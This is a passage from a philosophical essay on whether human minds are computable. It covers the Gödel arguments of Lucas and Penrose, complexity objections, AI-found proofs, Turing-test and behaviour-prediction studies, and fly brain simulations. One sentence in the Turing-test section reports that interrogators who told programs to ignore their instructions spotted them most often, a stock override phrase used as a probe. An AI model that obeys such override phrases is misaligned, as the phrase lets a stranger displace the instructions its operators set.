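Other sceptics think the obstacle lies in the complexity of living things. Landgrebe and Smith defend their long-standing view that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They are responding partly to the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right and the brain is such a system, a suitable computer could simulate it.

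Landgrebe and Smith call the principle a conjecture, but their main reply is that we cannot obtain the brain's equations or its present state. They are strict materialists, and they do not claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew both. Nobody can measure the state of every particle in a brain, which also constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

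They add an argument about learning that relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as averaging over all possible cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble in which each round multiplies your money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the mean wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies your money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected fortune after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50p.

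Machine learning relies on the assumption that new cases will come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life and its surroundings are not ergodic, so this assumption never holds and good results in training do not guarantee good results in the future.

Landgrebe and Smith's own example shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to imitate. A few lines of code and a source of random numbers will produce fortunes that rise and fall just as the players' do. Landgrebe and Smith say the example does not generalise to real complex systems, because these lack recurrent patterns. On that account, the lack of patterns makes imitation impossible, rather than non-ergodicity, and conversation is full of patterns. People also have only past experience to learn from, and it gives them no guarantees about the future.

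Simon makes a related point about Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book. He takes them to argue that people cope with complex systems such as weather and markets, that a computer could do so only with an adequate model of these systems, and that nobody can build one. He replies that people do not cope in any sense that requires such a model. Most investors fail to beat the market, and people who do not know whether it will rain on a certain day next month pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Rules of thumb like this one, he argues, are easy to compute.

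He also says a machine can have human-level intelligence without being exactly like a person. The drum machines of the 1980s could not reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing, but they still made music. This is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts that machines can be intelligent, but it is less help to someone who wants a machine to pass for a person, since listeners could hear the difference.

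If Landgrebe and Smith are right, engineers will never find a program that behaves like a person, though one may exist. Their argument is strongest against plans to write down a brain's equations. Language models learned to converse without anyone supplying such equations, but Landgrebe and Smith consider these systems only partial models and dispute the tests on which the systems do well.

### Whether life itself is uncomputable

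In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that no algorithm can completely capture what any organism does. They argue that an organism has to pick out what is relevant from a world with no fixed list of features before it can apply any rule. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will die without food. They argue that an algorithm works in a small world where all the problems are already well defined, and nothing in that world is relevant to it because it has no needs of its own.

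The first part of this resembles Dreyfus's complaint that programs could not find the relevant facts. Trained networks now often find them. The second part may be true, but it concerns whether anything matters to the machine, and a machine to which nothing matters could still produce the same behaviour.

Their other argument comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. A cell's enzymes make its other parts, and those parts help make the enzymes, so every producer in the system is the product of another. Rosen argued that no algorithm can completely describe a system with such loops. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that living things are a counterexample to the bold physical thesis.

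A loop of this kind does not seem to be enough to make a system uncomputable. Programmers can write programs that print their own text, and a simulation can calculate each part's next state from the present states of all the others. Jaeger and colleagues also mention a "starting problem", in which none of the parts can work until the rest are there. But a cell inherits a full set of parts from its parent, and a simulation could also start with all of them.

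Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are sympathetic to the idea of an uncomputable element in life, but they also doubt arguments of this type. They argue that an organism can maintain itself only if its parts respond consistently, and algorithms can describe consistent responses. They point out that biologists in this tradition illustrated self-maintaining systems with a computer program, Bittorio, in which a ring of cells change state according to a simple fixed rule.

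Jaeger and colleagues accept that a simulation can approximate parts of what an organism does, but deny only that it could ever be complete. The missing part would matter to the question about behaviour only if it made a difference that an observer could notice, and they do not identify such a difference.

### Agency and evolved circuits

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think agency, the capacity to decide what to do, is a better candidate for something uncomputable. They argue that if every mental process is a computable step that follows from the one before, no one ever makes a decision, and our experience of deciding must be false. They conjecture that living things may have evolved to exploit some uncomputable process that interrupts this chain of steps. Its influence would have to be very small, because a large disruption would destroy the regularity that keeps an organism alive.

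The argument conflates being computable with being determined. An oracle machine is uncomputable, but the previous step and the oracle's answer determine each step it takes. So finding something uncomputable in the brain would not by itself leave room for a decision. A random process would interrupt this chain of determined steps, but it adds no computing power if its probabilities are computable. Whether chance could make anyone free is a separate question.

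As a physical example, they describe an experiment in which Garvie and colleagues evolved electronic circuits to steer robots by sight. A search program repeatedly varied the transistors on a chip and the connections between them, and kept the versions that worked best. The controllers did well, but they performed much worse on another chip, or even on another part of the same chip, because they depended on small electrical effects peculiar to the spot where they evolved. The researchers analysed the circuits and wrote algorithms that should have been equivalent, but these did not produce the same behaviour.

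Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find it hard to imagine how one could separate such dynamics from the material and show them to be computable. But a simpler explanation for the failure is that the algorithms left out electrical effects that mattered. Nerve cells may also depend on fine physical detail, so a brain simulation based on a wiring diagram could fail for the same reason, but this is not evidence that a simulation that included the detail would fail. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands leave open whether brains work this way, and acknowledge that nobody has proved that undecidable processes exist in nature. The existing proofs of undecidability concern mathematical models that contain some infinity, such as unlimited precision.

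### What a measurement could show

No record of a brain's behaviour could prove that it does something uncomputable, because every record is finite and some program reproduces any finite record. Suppose the output of a piece of brain tissue seemed to indicate correctly whether programs halt. We could check a "yes" by running the program until it stopped, but running it would never confirm a "no", so each "no" would need a mathematical proof. Even if the tissue gave a long series of right answers to very hard questions, it might be using an algorithm that we had not thought of.

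Measuring a probability does not avoid this problem. Ord and Kieu calculate that 2^(*j* + 2*k* − 2) tosses are enough to estimate a coin's bias to within 1/2ᵏ, with at most a 1/2ʲ chance of error. For *k* = 10 and *j* = 10, this is about 270 million tosses. Each further binary digit multiplies the number by four, so *k* = 50 requires about 3 × 10³² tosses, which would take 10¹⁶ years at a billion tosses a second. Even then, infinitely many computable numbers would begin with the same fifty digits.

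Evidence would therefore have to come through a theory. *Provability vs. Execution* says that showing a physical process can't be simulated requires showing that its transition from one state to the next depends on the answer to an undecidable problem. Neuroscientists would need a well-tested law with this consequence for nerve cells. They would also need to work out enough of its predictions, case by case, to show that experiments agree with the law and disagree with its computable rivals. No existing theory of the nerve cell is of this kind.

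It is easier to test whether brains use exact real numbers. Experimenters can change the strength of a connection between neurons by smaller and smaller amounts and look for a point where they can no longer distinguish the effect from the cell's noise. If there is such a point, any further digits of the connection's strength carry no usable information, and a simulation can replace them with random ones.

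## Whether Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines

Some philosophers and mathematicians think logic alone can show that the mind is uncomputable. They argue from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about the limits of mathematical proof.

### The theorem and its condition

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all so precise that a machine can check whether something is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In the form that Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is this:

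*If a formal system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute.*

Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, much as Turing later numbered machines, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs. For any such system *F*, he could then construct a sentence *G* that is true if and only if *F* does not prove *G*. If *F* did prove *G*, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is plain arithmetic. *F* would then prove both *G* and its negation, which would make it inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is true.

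Most of the later dispute is about the words "if *F* is consistent". The reasoning of the last paragraph can be carried out in *F*, so *F* proves the conditional "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it would prove *G*, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

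### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) argued that the first theorem refutes mechanism, by which he meant the view that minds can be explained as machines. His argument has roughly these steps.

1. Whatever truths of arithmetic a machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
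3. I can see that this sentence is true.
4. So I can do something the machine cannot, and it is not an adequate model of my mind.
5. The same goes for any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of my mind.

Lucas supported step 1 by pointing out that a machine has finitely many parts, so it has only a definite number of initial assumptions and kinds of operation. One can write these down as axioms and rules, and a record of the machine's work is then a formal proof. The machine may even contain a randomising device, as long as it chooses only among permitted steps.

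A mechanist could respond by adding the missing sentence to the machine, but this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine built to keep adding Gödel sentences automatically would have a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which the mechanist first specifies a machine and the mind then finds a fault in it. He denied only that one machine could copy all mental behaviour, not that a machine could copy any particular piece of it. Similarly, every number has a greater one, but no number is greater than all the rest.

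Lucas thought that refuting mechanism removed perhaps the most compelling argument against free will. If people were machines, their construction and the information they took in would determine everything they did, apart from some random choices. He held that one could now accept science without seeing people as automata. He granted that other arguments against freedom remained, and gave a fuller account in *The Freedom of the Will* (1970).

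Even if Lucas is right that minds are not machines, determinism could still be true. Turing's oracle machine is deterministic but not computable, and Savelyev (2018), in *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence*, calls it a common misconception that deterministic laws must be computable.

### Turing's reply and human error

Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He said that people often give wrong answers too, and that when we find a question a machine gets wrong, we have beaten only that machine, not all machines at once.

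Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior. He argued that if a mind can do one thing that a machine can't, however trivial, it is not that machine, and that the method works against any machine anyone names. This seems a fair answer to Turing's remark about beating one machine at a time.

The remark about wrong answers is harder to dismiss, because Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems, which by the usual rules of logic prove every statement, including their own Gödel sentences. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas objected that we would then be prepared to say anything, when in fact we contradict ourselves by mistake and take one of the statements back when we notice. He also considered a machine with a rule for hiding its contradictions, such as rejecting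 the longer of two conflicting proofs, but dismissed such a rule as arbitrary and irrational.

But a mind could be somewhat arbitrary and still be a machine. Language models sometimes produce contradictory statements without producing every possible statement, because they, like people, don't derive every consequence of their earlier statements.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) rejects Lucas's conclusion but prefers not to base his objection on human error. If error were the argument's only flaw, we could recognise Gödel sentences only because our reasoning was basically unsound, which he finds implausible. He grants that our reasoning may be sound, in that it leads only to truths once we correct our slips, and looks for a different flaw in Lucas's argument.

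### Whether I can see that the sentence is true

Putnam made a more damaging objection in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. We have proved only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To do better than *F*, we would have to know that *F* is consistent.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard it can be to see that a formal system is consistent. His example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Nobody knew whether it was true when Koellner wrote, and it was proved only in November 2026, with the help of AI. For 167 years, then, no mathematician could simply see that the system was consistent.

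One can do the same with any program by adding to arithmetic the axiom that the program never halts. The resulting system is consistent exactly when the program never halts. Someone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could therefore solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Koellner points out that Lucas cannot assume that people have this ability, because that would assume his conclusion.

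Lucas argued that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, since thought would be impossible without consistency. But I can conclude from this that a particular machine is consistent only if I know that I am that machine. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that I am a machine but cannot find out which one.

Savelyev illustrates the difficulty with an imagined exchange. An experimenter gives a mathematician the specification of a machine and tells him that it computes everything he prints. The mathematician replies that he is sound, so if the machine computes him, it is sound too and its Gödel sentence is true. The experimenter asks whether he will print that sentence. He has to say no, because he doesn't know that the machine computes him. So he has not yet done anything that the machine cannot do.

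He might try to find out by having his brain examined, but he would then be relying on his senses as well as his powers of proof, as Chalmers observes. It is not contradictory for a machine to learn from outside evidence that it is consistent, even though it could not have proved this unaided.

Penrose tried to close the gap in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that if we were shown the system behind our own reasoning, we would recognise its axioms as true and its rules as valid, because we could hardly rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers answers that a program simulating a whole brain can always be converted into a list of axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

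In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) called it far-fetched that natural selection should have produced such an algorithm, because it would have to handle mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, which was no use to our remote ancestors. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity to understand. That is plausible, but a general capacity could be computable too, so his argument counts only against an algorithm that evolved specially for mathematics.

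### Penrose's new argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require me to recognise my own program. Chalmers thought most critics had missed it, and that it avoided the obvious flaws of the earlier arguments. It goes like this, where *F* is any formal system.

1. Suppose that *F* captures every method of mathematical proof open to me, or for short, that I am *F*.
2. I know that my methods are sound. So if I am *F*, then *F* is sound, and so is *F*′, the system that results from adding "I am *F*" to *F* as an axiom.
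3. So if I am *F*, the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. I have just proved the statement in step 3. So if I am *F*, then *F* can prove it too.
5. *F*′ also has the axiom "I am *F*", so it can prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. No sound system can do that, so I am not *F*.

The claim that I know my methods to be sound leads to a contradiction. Gödel's technique can be used to construct a sentence *S* that means "I cannot prove *S*", where a proof may use any method open to me. Suppose I could prove *S*. My methods prove only truths, so *S* would be true, and I could not prove it. Therefore I cannot prove *S*. But that is what *S* states, so I have proved it.

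This contradiction follows from just two assumptions about proof: whatever I can prove is true, and once I have proved something, I can prove that I can prove it. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that the two are inconsistent when they apply to all sentences. Stern goes through Penrose's reasoning line by line in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* and finds that it uses both assumptions.

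Chalmers derived a similar contradiction from the premise that I am certain I am consistent, plus some modest assumptions about how I reason. Neither proof requires me to be a machine. A being with uncomputable powers would run into the same problem, so Penrose is wrong to blame his contradiction on the supposition that I am *F*. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound but cannot know it with the certainty the argument needs. Schwarz similarly objects that the argument assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge.

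Penrose responded by applying the assumption of soundness only to statements that some particular program never halts. He is right that a mind that asserts such statements exactly when they are true can trust itself without contradiction, because *S* is not such a statement and the mind never has to assert it. But the restriction seems to defeat his own argument, because "If I am *F*, the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true" is partly a statement about me and what I can prove, so it is excluded too. Stern finds that even a looser restriction, to statements of arithmetic, makes steps 2 and 4 invalid.

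Another approach is to change the theory of truth that the argument relies on. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) developed a consistent theory, DTK, that can express Penrose's reasoning, and showed that the reasoning is invalid in it. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejected, but still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

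### The proposed link to quantum physics

If mathematical understanding is not computable and the brain produces it, something physical in the brain must be uncomputable. Penrose looked for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states, but after a measurement only one remains, a change called collapse. Penrose suggests that gravity causes collapse once the states differ enough in how their mass is distributed. With Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, and that a collapse involving thousands of neurons could change the strengths of many connections at once. Physicists usually treat the outcome of a collapse as random, but Penrose conjectures that it follows a law and that no computer could calculate it.

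In 1996 he said his reasons for expecting an uncomputable law were far from conclusive, and a very similar theory by other physicists leaves the outcome entirely to chance. Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, cites a calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark that the combined states would typically break down too quickly in the brain to affect how it works, but does not think this rules out quantum effects there altogether.

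Gödel's method also applies to oracle machines, so Penrose's argument, if sound, would show that we are not oracle machines either. Penrose accepts this and infers that the missing law must lie beyond a hierarchy of ever stronger oracles. To me this suggests instead that one of the premises is false.

Unlike Lucas, he drew no firm conclusion about free will. He said he was unsure of his views on it, and that a sophisticated enough law might determine our choices and still fit our feeling of being free.

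### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle. He allowed that both might be true.

Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what an ideal human mathematician could prove. If the mathematician proves only truths, so does the machine. The machine's Gödel sentence is then true, but the machine cannot prove it. The mathematician cannot prove it either, and cannot refute it because it is true. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there is a problem the mind can never settle.

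Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every problem, but he did not claim to have proved either claim. He accepted that a machine equivalent to our mathematical intuition might exist, but said that we could not both know exactly which machine it was and know that it worked correctly.

Logicians have since made this precise. Koellner sets out axioms for what an ideal mathematician can know. She knows every truth of pure logic and whatever follows from things she knows, she knows only truths, and if she knows something, she knows that she knows it. From these and the usual axioms for arithmetic and truth, William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction. He and Timothy Carlson also worked out which claims about machines are consistent with the axioms:

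| Claim | Consistent with the axioms? | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the ideal mathematician can prove | Yes | Reinhardt, 1985 |
| She knows that some machine does | Yes | Carlson, 2000 |
| There is a particular machine that she knows to be the one | No | Reinhardt, 1985 |

Under these axioms, then, she could know that she was a Turing machine but not which one, much as Benacerraf had suggested. Lucas's conclusion does not follow from them, and Koellner finds it hard to see what further assumption Lucas and Penrose could be using. He showed that in DTK one can prove the disjunction but can neither prove nor refute either half.

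No real person is much like the ideal mathematician, who knows logical truths with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. A real person produces only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and any finite list of theorems can be printed by some program. So even a proof that the ideal mind surpasses every machine would not show that a machine couldn't match the mathematical work of anyone who has ever lived.

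### Proofs that AI has found

Penrose also makes a claim that depends less on logic, that mathematicians grasp the ideas behind proofs through a conscious understanding no computation could supply. AI systems have now solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that some 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI used a method from unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

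In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. The paper settled a long-standing question about infinite-dimensional spaces by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

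In principle, a program can find any formal proof by trying every possible string of symbols, but this would take far too long for hard theorems. It is now very difficult to believe that finding their proofs in a reasonable time requires uncomputable insight, because the systems that found these proofs run on ordinary digital computers. A defender of Penrose might say that the systems' insight came from the human mathematics they were trained on. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's proofs, and nobody had published a solution to either problem for the systems to copy.

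These successes do not affect the argument from Gödel's theorem. Any theorem that a proof checker verifies is provable in the checker's own formal system, but Lucas and Penrose argued from sentences that a machine's system cannot prove. Lucas had always expected machines to outdo people in nearly every other respect.

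## How closely machines have imitated people so far

Any finite sample of human behaviour is computable, because a lookup table could hold it. Experiments can add evidence that a program small enough to build responds to new inputs as people do. The programs tested so far run on digital computers, so a Turing machine could do whatever they do. But even a perfect score would cover only the tasks and lengths of time tested. It would not show that a Turing machine can match every human capacity, or that the program understands anything. A failure would not show that a Turing machine can't match people, because a later program may succeed.

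### Imitation games

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly. His standard for success was separate from this forecast and compares the machine with a man pretending to be a woman. In 2014 the organisers of one event nevertheless used the 70% figure to announce that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed. Its makers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this made the judges more forgiving of its poor conversation.

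Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran much better controlled games. Their 284 participants, students and paid online volunteers, played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The researchers told some of the language models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They told others only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background about the game and recent news. The games also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

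| Program | Persona | Length of game | Interrogators picked the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | up to 5 minutes | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | up to 5 minutes | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | up to 5 minutes | 64% |
| ELIZA | no | up to 5 minutes | 77% |
| GPT-4o | no | up to 5 minutes | 79% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 15 minutes | 44% |
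| ELIZA | no | 15 minutes | 83% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Interrogators did no better than that against the models with a persona, and did much worse against one of them, GPT-4.5. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 met Turing's forecast, about 25 years late, but narrowly missed it when the interrogators were students. ELIZA did not meet it, but did about as well as GPT-4o. Some people who judged ELIZA to be the human said an AI would not be so rude.

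A program that behaved exactly like the human players would win half its games, but GPT-4.5 won 73%. It seems to have fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than real people did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have done as well if they had also received the persona instructions. The interrogators also tested only a narrow range of behaviour, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Interrogators who typed something bizarre or told the program to ignore its instructions were the most accurate.

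Temtsin and colleagues deny that any language model has passed Turing's test as he described it. They set no time limit and also ran the game between a man and a woman, to get the comparison Turing wanted. By his standard, the language model GPT-4-Turbo failed badly, because interrogators identified it correctly in 36 of 37 games but identified the man in only 16 of 37.

The researchers suspect that machines did better in other studies because the games were short. Their own data give this little support, since the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. Jones and Bergen's models also passed in 15-minute games. The choice of model and its instructions may matter more. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt limited it to formal answers of no more than two sentences.

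A newer model has since passed in long games. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen, in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 Finnish speakers question ChatGPT 5.2 and another person in games that had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model wrote its own prompt after reading the description of the experiment given to the human players, so the researchers did not supply a persona. They did tell it to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one clue. Judges did worst when they went by language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. However, the sample is so small that judges who could tell the difference 60% of the time could easily have produced the same result.

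### Differences that people miss

Human judges may miss differences between people and machines that software can detect. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to automatic judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector of statistical patterns typical of language models, picked the human in 89% of pairs, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. The persona cut the interrogators' accuracy from 69% to 40% but made little difference to GPTZero's. The detector did poorly only with ELIZA, whose sentences do not come from a language model.

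*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in experiments with more than 3,800 human judges. The judges compared written answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. They did only slightly better than chance at picking the human answer from a pair when GPT-5 had written the other. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors was right 92.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 98.3% for the older GPT-4, so newer models are harder to detect, but their answers still differ from people's.

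These programs have not replicated human behaviour if that means producing outputs that no observer, including a detector, could tell from a person's. But the differences that Zhao and colleagues measured are mostly stylistic and give no reason to suspect that people do anything uncomputable. Speech is harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine.

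### Predicting what people choose

Predicting what people actually do is harder than producing replies that somebody might give, which is all a program needs to fool a stranger. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and Centaur had to predict each of these people's choices from the instructions and everything the person had seen and done so far.

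The researchers scored each prediction by the probability *p* that the model had given to the choice the person actually made. The overall score is the average of −ln *p*, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and psychologists' models designed for the particular experiments scored 0.56. Converting these averages back into probabilities gives

*e*^(−0.44) ≈ 64%, *e*^(−0.58) ≈ 56% and *e*^(−0.56) ≈ 57%.

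Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also did well on experiments outside its training data. For example, it was trained on a decision task with a story about spaceships, then tested on the same task with a story about magic carpets.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object that a model can predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose a gambler plays one slot machine fifty times and then a second machine fifty times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that used this rule to make its own choices would never change machines.

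They therefore let Centaur play by itself, with its own earlier choices as the record. In one game, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped halfway through. People usually change machines a few turns after such a swap, but in some runs Centaur never did. Llama without the extra training adapted better. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had also tested Centaur on the second game and found that its winnings and exploration were similar to people's. So whether Centaur behaves like a person depends partly on which features of the behaviour one measures. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some evidence in Centaur's favour, finding that theories developed on its simulated choices can hold for real people.

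Centaur's handling of instructions is a more serious problem. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to choose J every time. A person who received this order would presumably obey it. Centaur still predicted the choices of the original participants, who had received the normal instructions, better than the specialised models did. In two of the tasks it did so even when given only the list of earlier choices, so it must have relied partly on patterns in the sequence, such as how often people repeat a choice. The instructions did have some effect, since Centaur's predictions were best when the instructions were correct. But to replicate someone's behaviour, a program has to give the same outputs as that person for the same inputs, and instructions are among the inputs.

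*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds the complaint that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think and could have been trained on any behaviour, human or not. This is a good reason not to treat Centaur's success as evidence for computationalism, but it does not count against the claim that a computer can match people's choices.

### Imitating a particular person

Centaur's training data contain little information about what makes one participant different from another. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate specific individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, gave a language model the transcripts, and had it answer a long social survey as each person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses similar simulations to study opinions on Canadian AI policy, reports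 that Park's model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers, the model would match 68% of them.

Later tests were less encouraging. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes 19 studies in which Peng and colleagues simulated real people, building each simulation from more than 500 of the person's survey answers. Across 164 measures, the correlation between the simulated and the real person's responses averaged only 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The simulations were only modestly better than a language model given no information about the individual.

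The two results are largely compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, a program that always answers yes is right 90% of the time without distinguishing between individuals. A correlation measures how well the program predicts differences between people. Groups are therefore easier to simulate than individuals. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a language model scored 84% at predicting the direction in which groups would differ on opinion surveys, with predictions of no difference given half credit. A statistical model based on demographic data scored 77%.

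Wellyanto and colleagues also tested whether a program could pass for one of them with that author's friends and colleagues. The program could search ten years of the author's private messages. These judges chatted with two players for up to ten minutes about an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper. They preferred the program to a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author to the program in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. In the 20 rounds against the real author, the judges would have had to be right 15 times for the usual statistical test to show they could tell the two apart.

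### Simulating a fly's nervous system

None of these programs copies a brain. Researchers who want to simulate one usually begin with a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections, traced from electron microscope images. Much of the recent work is on the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the brain of an adult fly, with more than 125,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals that reach it, weighted by the number of connections they come through, and fires if the total passes a threshold. When the researchers switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed, although nobody had trained the simulation to do this.

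Newer simulations are larger and add a body. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a connectome of 166,700 neurons running on a single chip. The simulation in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and again responds to sensory input without training. Reflexes seem easier to reproduce than coordinated movement. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), reflexes still worked when engineered actuators moved the body, but coordinated movement needed substitutes for parts that the simulation lacked.

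Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain works. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, flies and makes sudden turns much as real flies do. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network that does not use the fly's wiring and learned partly by imitating recorded movements. The controller in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) is structured like the fly's connectome. But if such a controller also learns from practice, the practice may explain its success. To find out how much the wiring contributes, researchers have to compare the controller with one that has scrambled wiring and gets the same training.

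A connectome also leaves out much of what a brain does. It shows how many connections link two neurons but not exactly how strong they are. Researchers often have to predict which chemical a neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Shiu and colleagues gave all their neurons the same electrical properties and left out the slower chemical signals that change a fly's behaviour when, for instance, it is hungry. The connections were also fixed, so the simulated fly could not learn. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet simulated everything the worm does.

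A program could include what is missing, so these gaps are not evidence that brains do anything uncomputable. But the human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the largest of these fly simulations, and nobody has mapped its wiring.

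## The Chinese room: whether following a program is enough for understanding

If neither people nor detectors could tell a program's conversation from a human's, one could still ask whether the program understood anything. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that no program could by itself give a computer understanding, however well the computer performed.

### The man in the room

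Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story does not say whether he ate the hamburger, but one of the programs could infer that he did not, because it had a "script" of general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI held that the program literally understood the story and that its workings explained how people understand stories.

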